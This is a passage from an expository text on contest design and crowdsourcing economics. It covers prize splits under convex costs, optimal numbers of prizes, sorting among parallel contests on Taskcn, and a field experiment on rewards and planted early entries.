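A second prize of some size raises the total exactly when the average of this expression across skills is positive. In the example with three contestants, B(v) − A(v) is v² − 2v³, which is positive below a skill of 1/2 and negative above it. Its average is −1/6, and under linear cost g′ is the same for everyone, so the average of the whole expression is also negative. Under convex cost, g′ is larger for people who do little work, which gives more weight to low skills, where B(v) − A(v) is positive.

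Suppose a contribution b now costs bᵏ/v, so that a higher k means more convex costs. Each contestant then contributes the kth root of what she contributed before. The table compares the two rules for three values of k. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because changing k changes the cost of every level of quality.

| Cost | Total, winner-take-all | Total, split | Best entry, winner-take-all | Best entry, split |
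|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/v | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| b²/v | 0.980 | 0.866 | 0.544 | 0.433 |
| b⁶/v | 1.869 | 1.874 | 0.801 | 0.749 |

At k = 6, TopCoder's split finally produces a slightly larger total, but its best entry is still worse. A contestant with skill 0.25 raises her contribution from 0.467 to 0.525, while one with skill 1 lowers hers from 0.935 to 0.833.

An exponent of 6 is extreme: doubling the quality of an entry takes 64 times the effort. The split overtakes winner-take-all at an exponent of about 5.6, and it never raises the total by more than about 1.1 percent. Smaller second prizes start to help at lower exponents, once k exceeds 3. At k = 6, giving second place one sixth of the purse brings the total to 1.886. No second prize improves the best entry in this example, however convex the cost function is.

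Moldovanu and Sela's own example provides a stronger case for a second prize. Three contestants face quadratic costs, and the least able has at most twice the costs of the most able. Total contributions are highest when first place gets about 63 percent of the purse and second place about 37 percent, which is close to TopCoder's rule. By their formulas, this split raises the total by about 4 percent compared with a single prize. An entry fee that keeps out less able contestants can't replace the second prize here, because the best fee with a single prize is zero.

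They end with a joke about the economist Avinash Dixit, who offered $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They say they found "in experimental tests" that pain is a highly convex function of clapping time, so they recommend several prizes.

The case for a single prize also depends on contestants' skills being private. If all contestants have the same skill and know it, and costs are linear, every division of the purse that leaves last place with nothing produces the same expected total, according to a 1998 result by Barut and Kovenock that Moldovanu and Sela cite. *Choosing your own luck* discusses a theorem by Fang, Noe and Strack that more unequal prizes reduce effort in such contests when costs are at all convex and increase it when they are concave. When skills are private and vary, a large first prize also draws more work from the most skilled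 contestants, so slight convexity may not justify a second prize.

### More contestants, more prizes

Moldovanu and Sela compared one prize with two but did not find the best division of the purse in general. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, found the exact condition under which winner-take-all produces more total effort than any other rule that always pays out the purse. She also found that a sponsor who can choose the prizes freely gains nothing by dividing contestants into separate contests or adding knock-out rounds.

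With uniform skills and quadratic costs, a single prize is best for up to four contestants. With five, the sponsor should pay 4/5 of the purse to first place and 1/5 to second. With six, the best split is 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. In general, everyone except the bottom three receives a prize. The table applies Zhang's formulas to different numbers of contestants.

| Contestants | Prizes that maximize the total | Total, one prize | Total, these prizes | Best entry, one prize | Best entry, these prizes |
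|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One | 1.155 | 1.155 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 5 | Two: 80% and 20% | 1.278 | 1.291 | 0.596 | 0.553 |
| 10 | Seven, from 40% to 0.5% | 1.581 | 1.826 | 0.632 | 0.456 |
| 100 | 97, the largest 4% | 1.951 | 5.774 | 0.663 | 0.170 |

With five contestants, choosing the right prizes raises the total by only 1 percent. With 100, it nearly triples the total but lowers the quality of the best entry by about three quarters.

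In a winner-take-all contest with 100 people, most have almost no chance of winning and do almost nothing. Under quadratic cost, their first units of work would burden them very little, so the sponsor gains a lot by giving them a reason to start. Zhang's prizes do this by keeping competition at the level of a four-person contest. With eight contestants, for example, each person's expected prize is the same as if the sponsor had randomly split them into two groups of four and given half the purse to each group's winner.

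Zhang proved that winner-take-all always fails in a large enough field if the first unit of work has zero marginal cost. In *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel found that under the same condition, the sponsor of a large contest should give prizes to nearly all contestants. This condition is strong. A logo designer has to read the brief and open a drawing program before producing anything, so her first unit of quality may be among the hardest to produce.

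The best number of prizes also depends on how widely skills vary. With three contestants and quadratic costs, one prize is best in Zhang's example, where skills are uniformly distributed and go down to zero, while two are best in Moldovanu and Sela's example, where contestants are much more alike. Zhang confirmed that for uniform skills centered on 1/2, a wider spread makes a single prize more likely to be best. A sponsor expecting both professionals and beginners therefore has more reason to offer a single prize than one expecting people with similar training.

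### Sponsors who can use several entries

A company that wants two or three good logo designs to choose from may still do best by offering a single prize. In *Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests*, Archak and Sundararajan (2009) model a sponsor whose payoff is the value of the top k entries minus the prize money. They find that the whole budget should go to first place when costs are linear, contestants are risk-neutral and the field is large. Winner-take-all also does better in the three-person example, where the two best entries are together worth 0.467, compared with 0.300 under TopCoder's split.

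Archak and Sundararajan reach the opposite conclusion for contestants who are sufficiently risk-averse: the sponsor may do best to offer more prizes than the number of entries it wants. Risk aversion is probably a better defense of TopCoder's rule than convex costs, which justify extra prizes mainly in contests with many entrants. A programmer who spends a week on a component may care a good deal about the difference between $375 and nothing.

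Other sponsors may value many adequate entries more than a few excellent ones, and Elkind and colleagues give the example of a survey. They consider a sponsor who counts the entries that reach a threshold and ignores any quality beyond it. If prizes depend only on rank, this sponsor should always give equal prizes to the top j contestants, where j depends on the threshold and the distribution of skill.

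With three contestants, uniform skills and linear cost, the sponsor should split the purse equally between the top two if the threshold is below 1/12, and give it all to the winner if the threshold is higher. TopCoder's unequal split is never better than both of these rules. But the sponsor can do much better by ignoring rank and dividing the purse equally among everyone who reaches the threshold. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.05.

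| Prize rule | Lowest skill that reaches 0.05 | Expected number of adequate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.422 | 1.73 |
| Two thirds and one third | 0.387 | 1.84 |
| Half each to the top two | 0.363 | 1.91 |
| Equal shares for all who reach 0.05 | 0.131 | 2.61 |

Under equal shares, nobody has a reason to contribute more than 0.05, so the total is about 0.13, compared with 0.5 under winner-take-all. The city mapping street noise would accept the lower total if it needed only a rough reading from every street.

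Many sponsors fall between these extremes because they value quality only up to a point, as may be true for software that only has to meet a specification. Elkind and colleagues prove that the best rank prizes for such sponsors have at most three different sizes, and that the best set of equal prizes achieves at least half as much. In one of their examples, three contestants have uniformly distributed skills and quality beyond about 0.16 is worthless. Dividing the purse three to one, Galton's ratio, gives the sponsor 0.259, which is less than 1 percent more than the 0.257 from winner-take-all. Two equal prizes give at most 0.250, and TopCoder's rule does almost exactly as well as Galton's.

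For risk-neutral contestants, an equal share of the purse is worth as much as an equal chance of winning all of it. Some research funders use lotteries of this kind. The British Academy, for example, awards certain grants at random among the proposals that meet a quality threshold. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, shows that a lottery among those who meet a threshold can maximize total effort when a very large number of equally able people compete for a fixed number of equal prizes. The lottery attracts people who would have stayed out if only the best could win. The result holds when errors in judging are small, but when they are larger, the funder should give the prizes to the best performers. Because the model assumes equal ability, it leaves out the main drawback of a lottery in the earlier examples, which is that the most skilled contestants stop trying to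 excel.

### Prizes that encourage people to enter

Unlike the models above, *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) includes the fixed effort needed to enter, such as the time it takes to understand the task. Its contestants are equally able and decide both whether to enter and how hard to work. In the symmetric equilibrium, each enters with some probability and chooses a quality at random.

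Ghosh and McAfee show that giving every entrant a small payment attracts more people and may increase the total contribution, but never improves the expected best entry. Charging an entry fee and passing the money on to the winner can improve the best entry.

Suppose three people could compete for $1,000. Entering takes each of them $100 of effort, and the quality of an entry is proportional to any effort beyond that. Someone who enters and submits the minimum wins only if both others stay out. In equilibrium she breaks even, so there must be a 10 percent chance of winning the $1,000 to offset her $100 of effort. Each person therefore enters with probability 68 percent, and the best entry reflects $501 of further effort on average. The table compares this with two other rules.

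| Rule | Chance that each person enters | Average work in the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to the winner | 68% | $501 |
| $900 to the winner, $50 to each other entrant | 76% | $460 |
| $1,000 to the winner, plus a $50 fee from every entrant | 62% | $515 |

The $50 payments bring in more people, but they also reduce what an entrant gains by winning. The fee has the opposite effects. It would be harder to justify on a platform that depends on newcomers, who may not know whether they are any good until they try.

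Ghosh and McAfee reach a different conclusion for question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where the reward is readers' attention. A site cannot move attention from the second answer to the first, because most people who read the second have already read the first. Rewarding lower ranks therefore does not reduce the winner's reward. To get the best answers, the site should give as much attention as it can to every rank except the last possible one. If writing a poor answer takes little effort, this means hiding only the worst answer, and only when everyone who could contribute has done so.

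## Many tasks with different rewards on one platform

So far, each contest has stood alone, and a contestant could only enter or stay out. On Taskcn, a Chinese crowdsourcing site founded in 2006, people chose among many open tasks, from company slogans to whole websites. Sponsors set their own rewards and usually picked one winner, and the site kept 20 percent of the reward. For *Individual and Collective User Behavior in Crowdsourcing Services*, DiPalantino, Karagiannis and Vojnovic (2011) collected data on about 17,000 Taskcn tasks, which drew 1.7 million submissions over four years. The median reward was 160 yuan, or about $23.

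DiPalantino and Vojnovic's 2009 model shows how many people a reward attracts when other sponsors offer rewards at the same time.

### How contestants sort themselves

The model has two stages. Each contestant, who knows her own skill and every reward, first picks one contest. She then competes for its single prize, as in the basic all-pay auction, without knowing who else has picked it.

A contestant's choice of contest depends only on her expected prize, which is the reward multiplied by her chance of winning it. By the imitation argument, her expected profit rises with skill at a rate equal to her expected prize. If people across a range of skills are willing to enter either of two contests, their expected profit must be the same in both throughout that range. It must therefore rise at the same rate in both, so the expected prizes must be equal.

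Suppose a large platform has equal numbers of 100-yuan and 300-yuan contests, with an average of five contestants per contest. The most skilled contestant will win wherever she goes, so she picks a 300-yuan contest. Someone slightly less skilled may meet a stronger rival there, but 300 yuan with a small risk of losing is still better than a guaranteed 100. Less skilled contestants are more likely to meet stronger rivals, and at some skill level the chance of winning a 300-yuan contest falls to one third. A contestant at that level has an expected prize of 100 yuan there, the same as in a 100-yuan contest that nobody stronger has entered.

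When many people choose independently, the probability that a contest attracts no stronger rivals is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number it attracts. This probability is one third when m is ln 3, or about 1.10. With ten contestants for every pair of contests, 1.10 is 11 percent of the contestants, so the most skilled 11 percent enter only 300-yuan contests. Everyone else is equally likely to enter either kind. The 300-yuan contests therefore attract 1.10 + 4.45 = 5.55 entrants on average, and the 100-yuan contests attract 4.45.

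With more reward levels, there are more skill cutoffs. Contestants below each cutoff are also willing to try for the next lower reward, so the least skilled are spread across every reward level that attracts anyone.

This sorting depends on the tasks needing similar skills. DiPalantino and Vojnovic also analyze tasks that need unrelated skills, where an excellent logo designer may be a poor translator, and again find an explicit link between rewards and participation.

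### Why participation is logarithmic in the reward

The least skilled contestant can win only if nobody else enters her contest. If a contest with reward R attracts λ(R) entrants on average, this happens with probability e^(−λ(R)), so her expected prize is R·e^(−λ(R)). That must come to the same amount, c, in every contest that attracts anyone. Solving for λ(R) gives

λ(R) = ln(R/c) = λ + ln(R/G),

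where λ is the average number of entrants per contest and G is the geometric mean of the rewards, both taken over the contests that attract people. In the example, G is 173 yuan, and ln(300/173) is 0.55.

The logarithm appears because each additional expected rival cuts an entrant's chance of having no rivals by 63 percent. To make up for one more rival, a sponsor has to multiply the reward by 2.72. Multiplying it by ten brings in only ln 10, or about 2.3, more entrants, whether the contest had five or 50 before.

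Rewards below c attract nobody. With five contestants per contest, c is only 1.17 yuan, so almost any reward will draw someone.

Now suppose there are only 0.4 contestants per contest, or 0.8 for each pair. If they all enter 300-yuan contests, the least skilled contestant is alone with probability 45 percent, so her expected prize is 135 yuan. A 100-yuan contest would give her at most 100 yuan even if she were sure to win, so the 100-yuan contests stay empty. (Applying the formula to all the contests would give the 100-yuan ones −0.15 entrants each.) A sponsor offering 100 yuan would have to raise the prize above 135 yuan to get any entries, even though 45 percent of the 300-yuan contests are also empty. In this example, the 100-yuan contests attract entrants only when the platform has more than 0.55 contestants per contest.

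### What a platform should do with its rewards

A platform that doubles all its rewards leaves the number of entrants in each contest unchanged, because participation depends on the ratio R/G. Everyone contributes twice as much, but the higher rewards can add entrants only by drawing people from outside the platform, a possibility the model leaves out.

The number of entrants is also a poor measure of the benefit of a higher reward. If skills are uniform between 0 and 1, a 300-yuan contest attracts only a quarter more entrants than a 100-yuan contest, but its best entry is worth about four times as much on average, 119 compared with 30. (One unit is what the most skilled contestant can produce with one yuan's worth of effort.) A contestant in the lower 89 percent contributes the same amount in both contests, since her expected prize and profit are the same. Most of the difference comes from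 the top 11 percent, who all enter the 300-yuan contests.

The table shows what happens if a platform divides 400 yuan differently within each pair of contests, still with ten contestants per pair.

| Rewards in each pair | Sum of all contributions | Sum of the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 yuan | 244 | 141 |
| 100 and 300 yuan | 261 | 148 |
| 400 yuan and nothing | 320 | 170 |

A platform that values total effort, regardless of the task, should offer its whole budget as the reward in one contest. By revenue equivalence, the total effort in a contest equals the reward times the expected skill of its second most skilled entrant. With a single contest, that entrant is the second most skilled person on the whole platform, who is at least as skilled as the second most skilled entrant in any one of several contests.

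If the platform values only the strongest entry in each task, it gains less from concentrating rewards, 21 percent in the table compared with 31 percent for the total. It may also have more to lose, because moving from equal rewards to 100 and 300 yuan raises the best entry in one task from 70 to 119 but lowers it in the other from 70 to 30. If one task is a logo and the other a website, a better logo won't make up for an unusable website, so equal rewards may be wiser.

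Most platforms leave these decisions to sponsors, who compete for the same people. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) model this competition in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, where each sponsor divides a fixed budget by rank and costs are linear. They find that a sponsor who wants to maximize either total effort or the quality of the best entry does best with a single prize, whatever the other sponsors do. A sponsor who only wants to attract as many people as possible above some level of skill does best with equal prizes for the top few.

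The problem is harder when contestants choose only which contest to enter and sponsors award prizes directly by skill. *Competition among Parallel Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a sponsor's best response in this setting is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The paper also gives an efficient way to approximate the best response as closely as the sponsor likes.

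### Comparing the model with Taskcn

DiPalantino and Vojnovic compared their formula with data from Taskcn's 2008 contests. Participation rose with the reward at a diminishing rate, as the model predicts, but by more than 2.3 entrants for each tenfold increase in the reward. The fit improved as they restricted the data to more experienced users.

For a site as crowded as Taskcn, the model predicts that submissions barely rise with the reward. Design tasks received an average of 49 submissions, so a tenfold increase in the reward should have raised that number by less than 5 percent. Newcomers may have made the actual increase steeper by pursuing large rewards without considering how many others would do the same. Large rewards may also have attracted people who would otherwise have entered nothing, whereas the model assumes a fixed population choosing among contests.

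The 2011 study also divided rewards into ten ranges and looked at which ranges each worker tried for. Half of the workers made more than 40 percent of their submissions in a single range, and half of the workers made 90 percent in three ranges. The favorite range differed widely between workers. DiPalantino and colleagues take this as evidence that workers sort themselves by skill.

The pattern only partly fits the model. Workers went above their favorite reward range more often than below it, with median shares of 30 and 10 percent, roughly as the model implies for people with a minimum acceptable reward but no maximum. But in the model, such people are equally likely to enter any contest above their minimum, while these workers concentrated on a few ranges. That concentration could still be consistent with the model if higher-reward tasks were scarce, or it could come from the site's menus,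 which let users filter tasks by reward.

### Whether users learned to choose better

In equilibrium, no contestant could gain by switching to a less crowded task. Yang, Adamic and Ackerman (2008), in *Crowdsourcing and Knowledge Sharing*, studied 3,112 tasks completed on Taskcn in its first year and a half. An average of 184 people competed for each task. Of the 185,429 users who submitted something, only 3.2 percent ever won, and about a third made at most three submissions and then stopped participating.

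Users who stayed moved toward tasks with fewer competitors and slightly toward those with higher rewards. Yet on average they did not win more often, and in the design category their success rate fell slightly. The 231 users who won at least five times accounted for 20 percent of all wins, and their wins came closer together over time. They had chosen less crowded tasks from their first attempt. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether these users were learning or their earlier wins gave them a reputation that influenced sponsors.

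DiPalantino and colleagues dispute the finding that most users fail to improve, attributing it to looking only at users' first few submissions. In their larger dataset, a typical worker's chance of winning and the reward she tried for both roughly doubled within 100 submissions. Average earnings per submission stayed flat at first, then more than doubled after a few tens of submissions. Some of this rise may reflect who stayed, because people who didn't find the site worthwhile probably left before their hundredth submission. That would still help explain why the equilibrium model fits experienced users better, since fewer of them would be people who chose badly.

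### Why these data cannot isolate the effect of the reward

Sponsors don't set rewards at random, so tasks with higher rewards may attract more submissions for other reasons. Programming tasks on Taskcn had a median reward of 80 yuan and received an average of eight submissions. Writing tasks had a median reward of 120 yuan and received an average of 296, largely because many of them asked for slogans, which anyone can attempt in a few minutes.

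The same problem arises within a category. Yang and colleagues had two professional designers rate 157 design tasks without seeing the rewards. Tasks with higher rewards required more skill (correlation 0.49) and less time from someone with that skill (correlation −0.44). The designers agreed with each other only moderately, which probably makes both correlations look weaker than they are.

These two relationships distort the apparent effect of the reward in opposite directions. If better-paid tasks are harder, fewer people can do them, so the reward appears to attract fewer entrants than it really does. It appears to attract more if those tasks are also quicker, because some people enter for the lighter work. One sponsor offered 2,000 yuan for the logo of a conference organized by a famous magazine, so designers may also have wanted that job for the publicity. The steeper slope on Taskcn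 could therefore come from the rewards, the tasks or both.

Users' behavior before submitting is similarly ambiguous. Tasks with higher rewards had many more views and registrations, but the increase in submissions was weaker, and a larger share of registrants gave up. Those registrants may have found that the task was beyond them or seen too many rivals. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) point out in *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* that separating these causes requires varying the reward while holding difficulty constant, which they did in a randomized test on the same site.

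### Guiding workers between contests

Even in equilibrium, people who choose independently will sometimes crowd into one contest and neglect another that is just as good. Deng and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that telling contestants how many rivals they have after they have chosen a contest doesn't change their choices or average contributions. Taskcn, by contrast, displayed a running count of registrations and submissions, so people who chose late could avoid a crowd.

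On TopCoder, contestants did some of this coordination themselves during the public registration phase. Signing up was not binding, and each contestant's rating was visible. Archak found that highly rated programmers registered early for the contests they wanted, which deterred others from entering them. He conjectures that this helps spread talent across contests and suggests that other platforms adopt similar systems.

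A platform can also recommend contests. *Dueling Contests and Platform's Coordinating Role*, a theoretical study in *Management Science*, models two firms that compete for the same people. When luck largely determines the results, the platform can raise total welfare by limiting the firms' budgets and recommending contests, even though nobody has to follow the recommendations. When ability determines the results, recommendations help only if the contests are sufficiently related. Otherwise, the platform should let people choose for themselves.

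In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose an algorithm, GRAF, to generate such recommendations for Tullock contests, in which more effort raises a worker's chance of winning but the best entry does not always win. GRAF puts workers in order and assigns each one to the contest that is best for her, given where those before her have gone. They judge the outcome by total effort and by regret, which is how much more a worker could have earned by entering a different contest.

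Workers who differ in many ways are hard to rank, so Thach and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write and repeatedly revise the code that ranks them. They trained this system on 50 small examples with ten workers and three contests, then tested it on larger ones. The table shows median results from 1,000 synthetic examples with 60 workers and five contests. Workers in these examples differed in both productivity and costs, and each entered one contest.

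| How workers chose | Total effort | Largest regret of any worker |
|---|---|---|
| Each repeatedly switched to her best contest | 108.3 | 1.95 |
| GRAF, arbitrary order | 111.6 | 2.33 |
| GRAF, order from the language model's code | 113.9 | 1.21 |

The language model's ordering raised total effort by only 2 percent over an arbitrary order but nearly halved the largest regret. In a simpler setting, where effort translated directly into output and cost, letting workers switch repeatedly produced slightly more effort than GRAF and no regret.

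In these tests, the algorithm is given every worker's productivity, costs and valuation of each prize, information that Taskcn did not have. A real platform would have to estimate these from past behavior. DiPalantino and colleagues suggest starting with the range of rewards that a worker usually tries for, which they consider a sign of her skill.

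## A field experiment on rewards and early strong entries

Liu and colleagues posted 148 tasks on Taskcn between June 3 and June 22, 2009, and randomly assigned each a reward of 100 or 300 yuan to isolate the effect of a higher reward. In some tasks, they also posed as a contestant and submitted a good solution early to see how later contestants would react.

### How the experiment worked

The tasks were 120 translations from Chinese into English, of graduate students' personal statements or company introductions, and 28 small programming jobs, such as a function that rates the strength of a password as the user types it. Raters can judge such work fairly objectively, so luck and taste matter less than for a logo. The median reward on the site for these kinds of tasks was 100 yuan (about $15), and the 90th percentile was 300 yuan.

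Each task stayed open for seven days and had one winner. At each reward level, 20 translation tasks had no planted entry, 20 had one from an account that had never won anything, and 20 had one from an account with past wins. A bilingual student wrote each planted translation and a native English speaker revised it. The planted entry could not win, but the contestants did not know that. For the programming tasks, the experiment varied only the reward.

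Graduate students who did not know the purpose of the study rated the entries from 1 to 7. A translation counted as valid only if it was neither a machine translation nor a copy of an earlier entry. Of the 3,671 translations, only 533 were valid. Valid translations typically scored 5 and machine translations 2.

### What the all-pay model predicts

In the basic model, a higher reward should not change the number of entrants, because everyone with positive skill already enters. Tripling the prize triples what each of them contributes.

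A minimum standard changes this prediction, because a higher prize makes more people willing to meet the standard. Suppose two contestants have skills drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and must contribute at least 1/4. With a prize of 1, only those with skill above 0.5 enter. With a prize of 3, the cutoff drops to 0.29, so each contestant's chance of entering rises from 50 to 71 percent.

These calculations assume that contestants cannot see each other's work. On Taskcn they often could, because the site displayed entries to everyone unless users protected them with a password. In the experiment, only 8 percent of the translations and 53 percent of the programs were protected. Liu and colleagues therefore also derived predictions for a sequential contest, in which contestants enter one at a time and see all earlier entries.

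Segev and Sela (2011), in *Sequential All-Pay Auctions with Head Starts*, analyze two contestants who contribute in turn. The second wins if she at least matches the first, so she either matches exactly or stays out. The first can win only by contributing enough that matching is not worthwhile for the second. In their example, the probability that a contestant has skill below x is √x. With a prize of 1, a first contestant with skill v contributes v²/4, and the second matches it if her own skill is at least v²/4.

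If the prize triples, the first contestant contributes three times as much, but the second is also willing to contribute up to three times as much. A higher reward therefore again improves quality without changing who enters.

Making entries visible hurts the sponsor, because the first contestant holds back when she knows that a rival can match her. Segev and Sela address this with a head start, which requires the second contestant to beat the first by some multiple. The table applies their formulas to the same example and compares the results with those of a contest with hidden entries.

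| Rule | Expected best entry | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Entries hidden | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| Second contestant sees the first entry | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Second sees the first entry and must double it | 0.129 | 0.157 |

If skills were uniformly distributed, letting the second contestant see the first one's entry would lead both to contribute nothing. Each extra 0.01 that the first contestant contributes keeps out only another 1 percent of possible rivals and takes her at least 0.01 in effort, so she contributes nothing, and the second contestant can then win with nothing too.

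*Multi-Stage Sequential All-Pay Auctions* (Segev and Sela, 2012) extends the analysis to more contestants. In the same example, suppose the best entry so far is 0.16. The last contestant will match it if her skill is at least 0.16. The contestant just before her needs a skill of at least 0.4, because the last contestant has a 60 percent chance of overtaking her if she matches the entry. A strong early entry can therefore deter people who could easily match it. Adding contestants can also lower the average quality of the best entry, which rises from 0.050 with two contestants to 0.074 with three, then falls to 0.064 with four.

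Liu and colleagues predicted that, for both hidden and visible entries, a higher reward would improve quality and a higher minimum standard would reduce the number of entrants. They did not predict whether a planted entry would raise or lower the quality of later entries.

### Effects on the number and quality of entries

The table gives the estimated effects for translation tasks, after adjusting for each task's difficulty and posting date.

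| Outcome per task | 300 yuan instead of 100 | Planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of translations | +9.7 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| Valid translations | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Invalid translations | +6.8 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Average quality of valid translations | +0.33 | −0.62 |
| Quality of the best translation | +0.29 (significant only at 10%) | −0.53 |

The higher reward cost a sponsor an extra 200 yuan (about $29) and brought in about ten more translations. Seven of them were invalid, so the sponsor got three more usable translations, of slightly higher quality.

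Programming tasks also attracted more entries at the higher reward, about six instead of four. Average quality rose only from 3.79 to 3.89 and the quality of the best entry from 4.78 to 5.00, and neither change was significant. But with only 28 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The increase in entries contradicts the prediction for a contest without a minimum standard. Liu and colleagues note that the prediction assumes risk-neutral contestants, which real users probably aren't. Another likely reason is that the model has only one contest, while Taskcn's users could choose among dozens or hundreds of open tasks. DiPalantino and Vojnovic's model includes this choice and predicts that tripling the reward adds ln 3, or about 1.1, entrants. The increase in the experiment was well over twice that, even counting only valid translations. Because rewards were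 assigned at random, other differences between the tasks cannot explain the larger increase.

### Better translators or better work

A higher reward could improve quality in two ways. People might work harder (an incentive effect), or the task might attract better people (a sorting effect). The all-pay formula for a single contest includes only the incentive effect.

Liu and colleagues separated the two with user fixed effects, which give each user their own baseline quality in the statistical model. The estimate then depends on whether the same person submits better work when the reward is higher. A user who translates well in every task therefore doesn't inflate the estimated effect of the reward by choosing the 300-yuan tasks.

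With this adjustment, the estimated effect of the reward on average valid quality fell from 0.33 to −0.03, with a margin of error of about ±0.26. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a within-person gain as large as 0.33, but a smaller gain is possible. The comparison also relies on only 43 percent of the users who submitted a valid translation, because the rest took part in just one task.

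To look at sorting directly, Liu and colleagues scored each user by the quality of their work during the experiment. Users who submitted valid translations to high-reward tasks scored 0.74 higher on average than those who submitted them to low-reward tasks. The score partly reflects effort, because a user who entered only one task is scored on that task alone.

Past winnings avoid that problem. Taskcn gave users one credit for every 100 yuan they had won, and Liu and colleagues took the median credit among the valid entrants to each task. Without a planted entry, the median averaged 0.45 in high-reward tasks and 0.05 in low-reward ones, and the difference was just short of significance at the 5 percent level. With a planted entry, the gap was smaller and not significant. Only 42 of the 949 translators were experienced, meaning they had won at least 100 yuan, but their valid translations were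 better on average, scoring 5.21 compared with 4.91.

DiPalantino and Vojnovic's model would produce this pattern. In their equilibrium, the most skilled people enter only the better-paid contests, and anyone willing to enter either kind contributes the same amount in both. User fixed effects compare the same people across both kinds of contest, so under this model the estimates should show no effect of the reward.

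If sorting explains most of the improvement, a sponsor who offers a higher reward gains partly by drawing good contributors away from other sponsors. Liu and colleagues posted eight tasks a day on a site that usually received about 12 new ones, so their 300-yuan tasks may have drawn good translators away from their own 100-yuan tasks. A sponsor who raises her reward alone could expect a similar benefit, but if every sponsor tripled their rewards, much of that benefit would probably disappear.

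Money can still make people work harder in other settings. The Innovation Growth Lab, a collector of innovation policy trials, summarizes an experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani on TopCoder in which cash incentives doubled problem-solving performance, while sorting contestants by skill improved it by only 5 percent. But that experiment compared a $1,000 group prize with no cash prize. A translator who has already decided to do a proper job for 100 yuan may have little room to improve when offered 300.

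### Why a strong early entry lowered quality

The planted entry reduced the number of valid translations by about 1.3 per task but had almost no effect on the number of invalid ones. It also deterred better users more than weaker ones. In high-reward tasks, the average of the median credits fell from 0.45 to 0.14, although this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

In the sequential model, a strong entry should discourage the least skilled people first. The experiment found the opposite, which an earlier version of the paper called "unpredicted by theory." Liu and colleagues suggest that a better theory would include both naive users, who submit a machine translation regardless of the competition because it takes almost no effort, and sophisticated users, who look for tasks they have a good chance of winning.

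Deterrence explains only part of the drop in quality. With user fixed effects, the planted entry still lowered average valid quality by 0.61, almost as much as before, so the same people apparently did worse work when a good translation was already visible. Some users may have made a low-effort attempt in case the sponsor had unusual taste, although a fully rational contestant would either try to beat the visible translation or stay out.

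Good contestants also had a reason to wait, because moving last is an advantage in a sequential contest. Experienced users submitted valid translations 0.72 days later than inexperienced users, after adjusting for task difficulty. This is consistent with waiting for that advantage, though they may simply have spent longer on their work.

Liu and colleagues conclude that platforms may want to protect entries with passwords and hide users' experience. The case for hiding entries is stronger than the case for hiding experience. *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions* (Jian, Li and Liu, 2025) also finds in theory that the best entry is better on average when contestants cannot see each other's work. But in the field experiment, it made no significant difference whether the planted entry came from an account with past wins.

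### A visible entry is not a minimum standard

Liu and colleagues call the planted entry a "soft reserve," after the reserve price in an auction. The two are much alike for a perfectly informed contestant in the sequential model, because with either one she must reach a certain quality to have any chance of the prize. In practice, they differ in ways that could explain why quality fell.

When a sponsor announces a standard, everyone knows what they must achieve. Only users who read the planted translation and could judge it would learn how good it was, and someone pasting text into a translation program had no reason to read it. The planted translation also did not disqualify worse entries. A weak contestant could still hope that the sponsor would overlook the planted translation's merits, whereas a sponsor who enforces a standard would reject a weak entry even if nobody else qualified.

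A standard also cannot win the prize. A translator who reaches it has to beat only the other contestants, but one who saw the planted entry had good reason to think that its author might be paid. And users can copy a visible entry, which is probably why the quality of invalid translations rose by 0.24 when there was a planted entry. That increase was significant only at the 10 percent level.

The experiment therefore does not refute the theory that a well-chosen minimum standard improves the best entry. In that theory, the standard excludes the least skilled contestants and makes the others work harder, but the planted entry did neither. A translation sponsor could test the theory more directly by announcing that machine translations would be rejected.

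The results may also depend on the site and the period. In 2009, machine translation was free but poor, so even a large number of machine-translated entries barely threatened a competent translator. Better software would narrow the three-point gap between valid and invalid entries and might discourage good translators even without a planted entry. The experiment also cannot show how rewards would affect a contest in which every entry was hidden, because users chose whether to hide their work.

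### Additional rivals on TopCoder

Contestants who see a strong entry learn that they face at least one serious rival. TopCoder's programming contests provide evidence on the effect of changing the number of rivals when contestants cannot move to another contest. Programmers did not know their room assignments until the contest began.

In the contests that Boudreau and colleagues analyzed, each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a mean of about 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero. With each additional competitor, the best score fell by 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single field of knowledge but rose by about 2.2 points on problems that drew on several.

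Average scores fell by a similar amount, 5.7 points, in contests without a cash prize. The programmers apparently competed for their ranking and public rating as well as for money, so changing only the cash reward might have affected them less than it affected Taskcn's translators.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 contests with cash prizes and estimated how the effect of having 19 competitors in a room instead of 17 varied with skill. The least skilled hardly changed their performance, those in the middle did worse, and the most skilled did better. More than 95 percent of the observations came from programmers below the skill level at which extra competition started to help. The all-pay formula predicts the same pattern, in which only the most skilled work harder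 as the field grows.

On Taskcn, the best translators could choose another task when they faced a strong rival, and many seem to have done so. TopCoder's best programmers had already committed to a room, which may be why they responded to competition by working harder instead of leaving.

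## How people bid in experiments

On Taskcn, Liu and colleagues could assign rewards at random, but they had to infer each translator's skill from ratings and past winnings. Most laboratory experiments avoid this problem by having contestants bid money instead of doing work. The experimenter privately tells each contestant what the prize is worth to her, and so knows every valuation and can compare each bid with the equilibrium bid.

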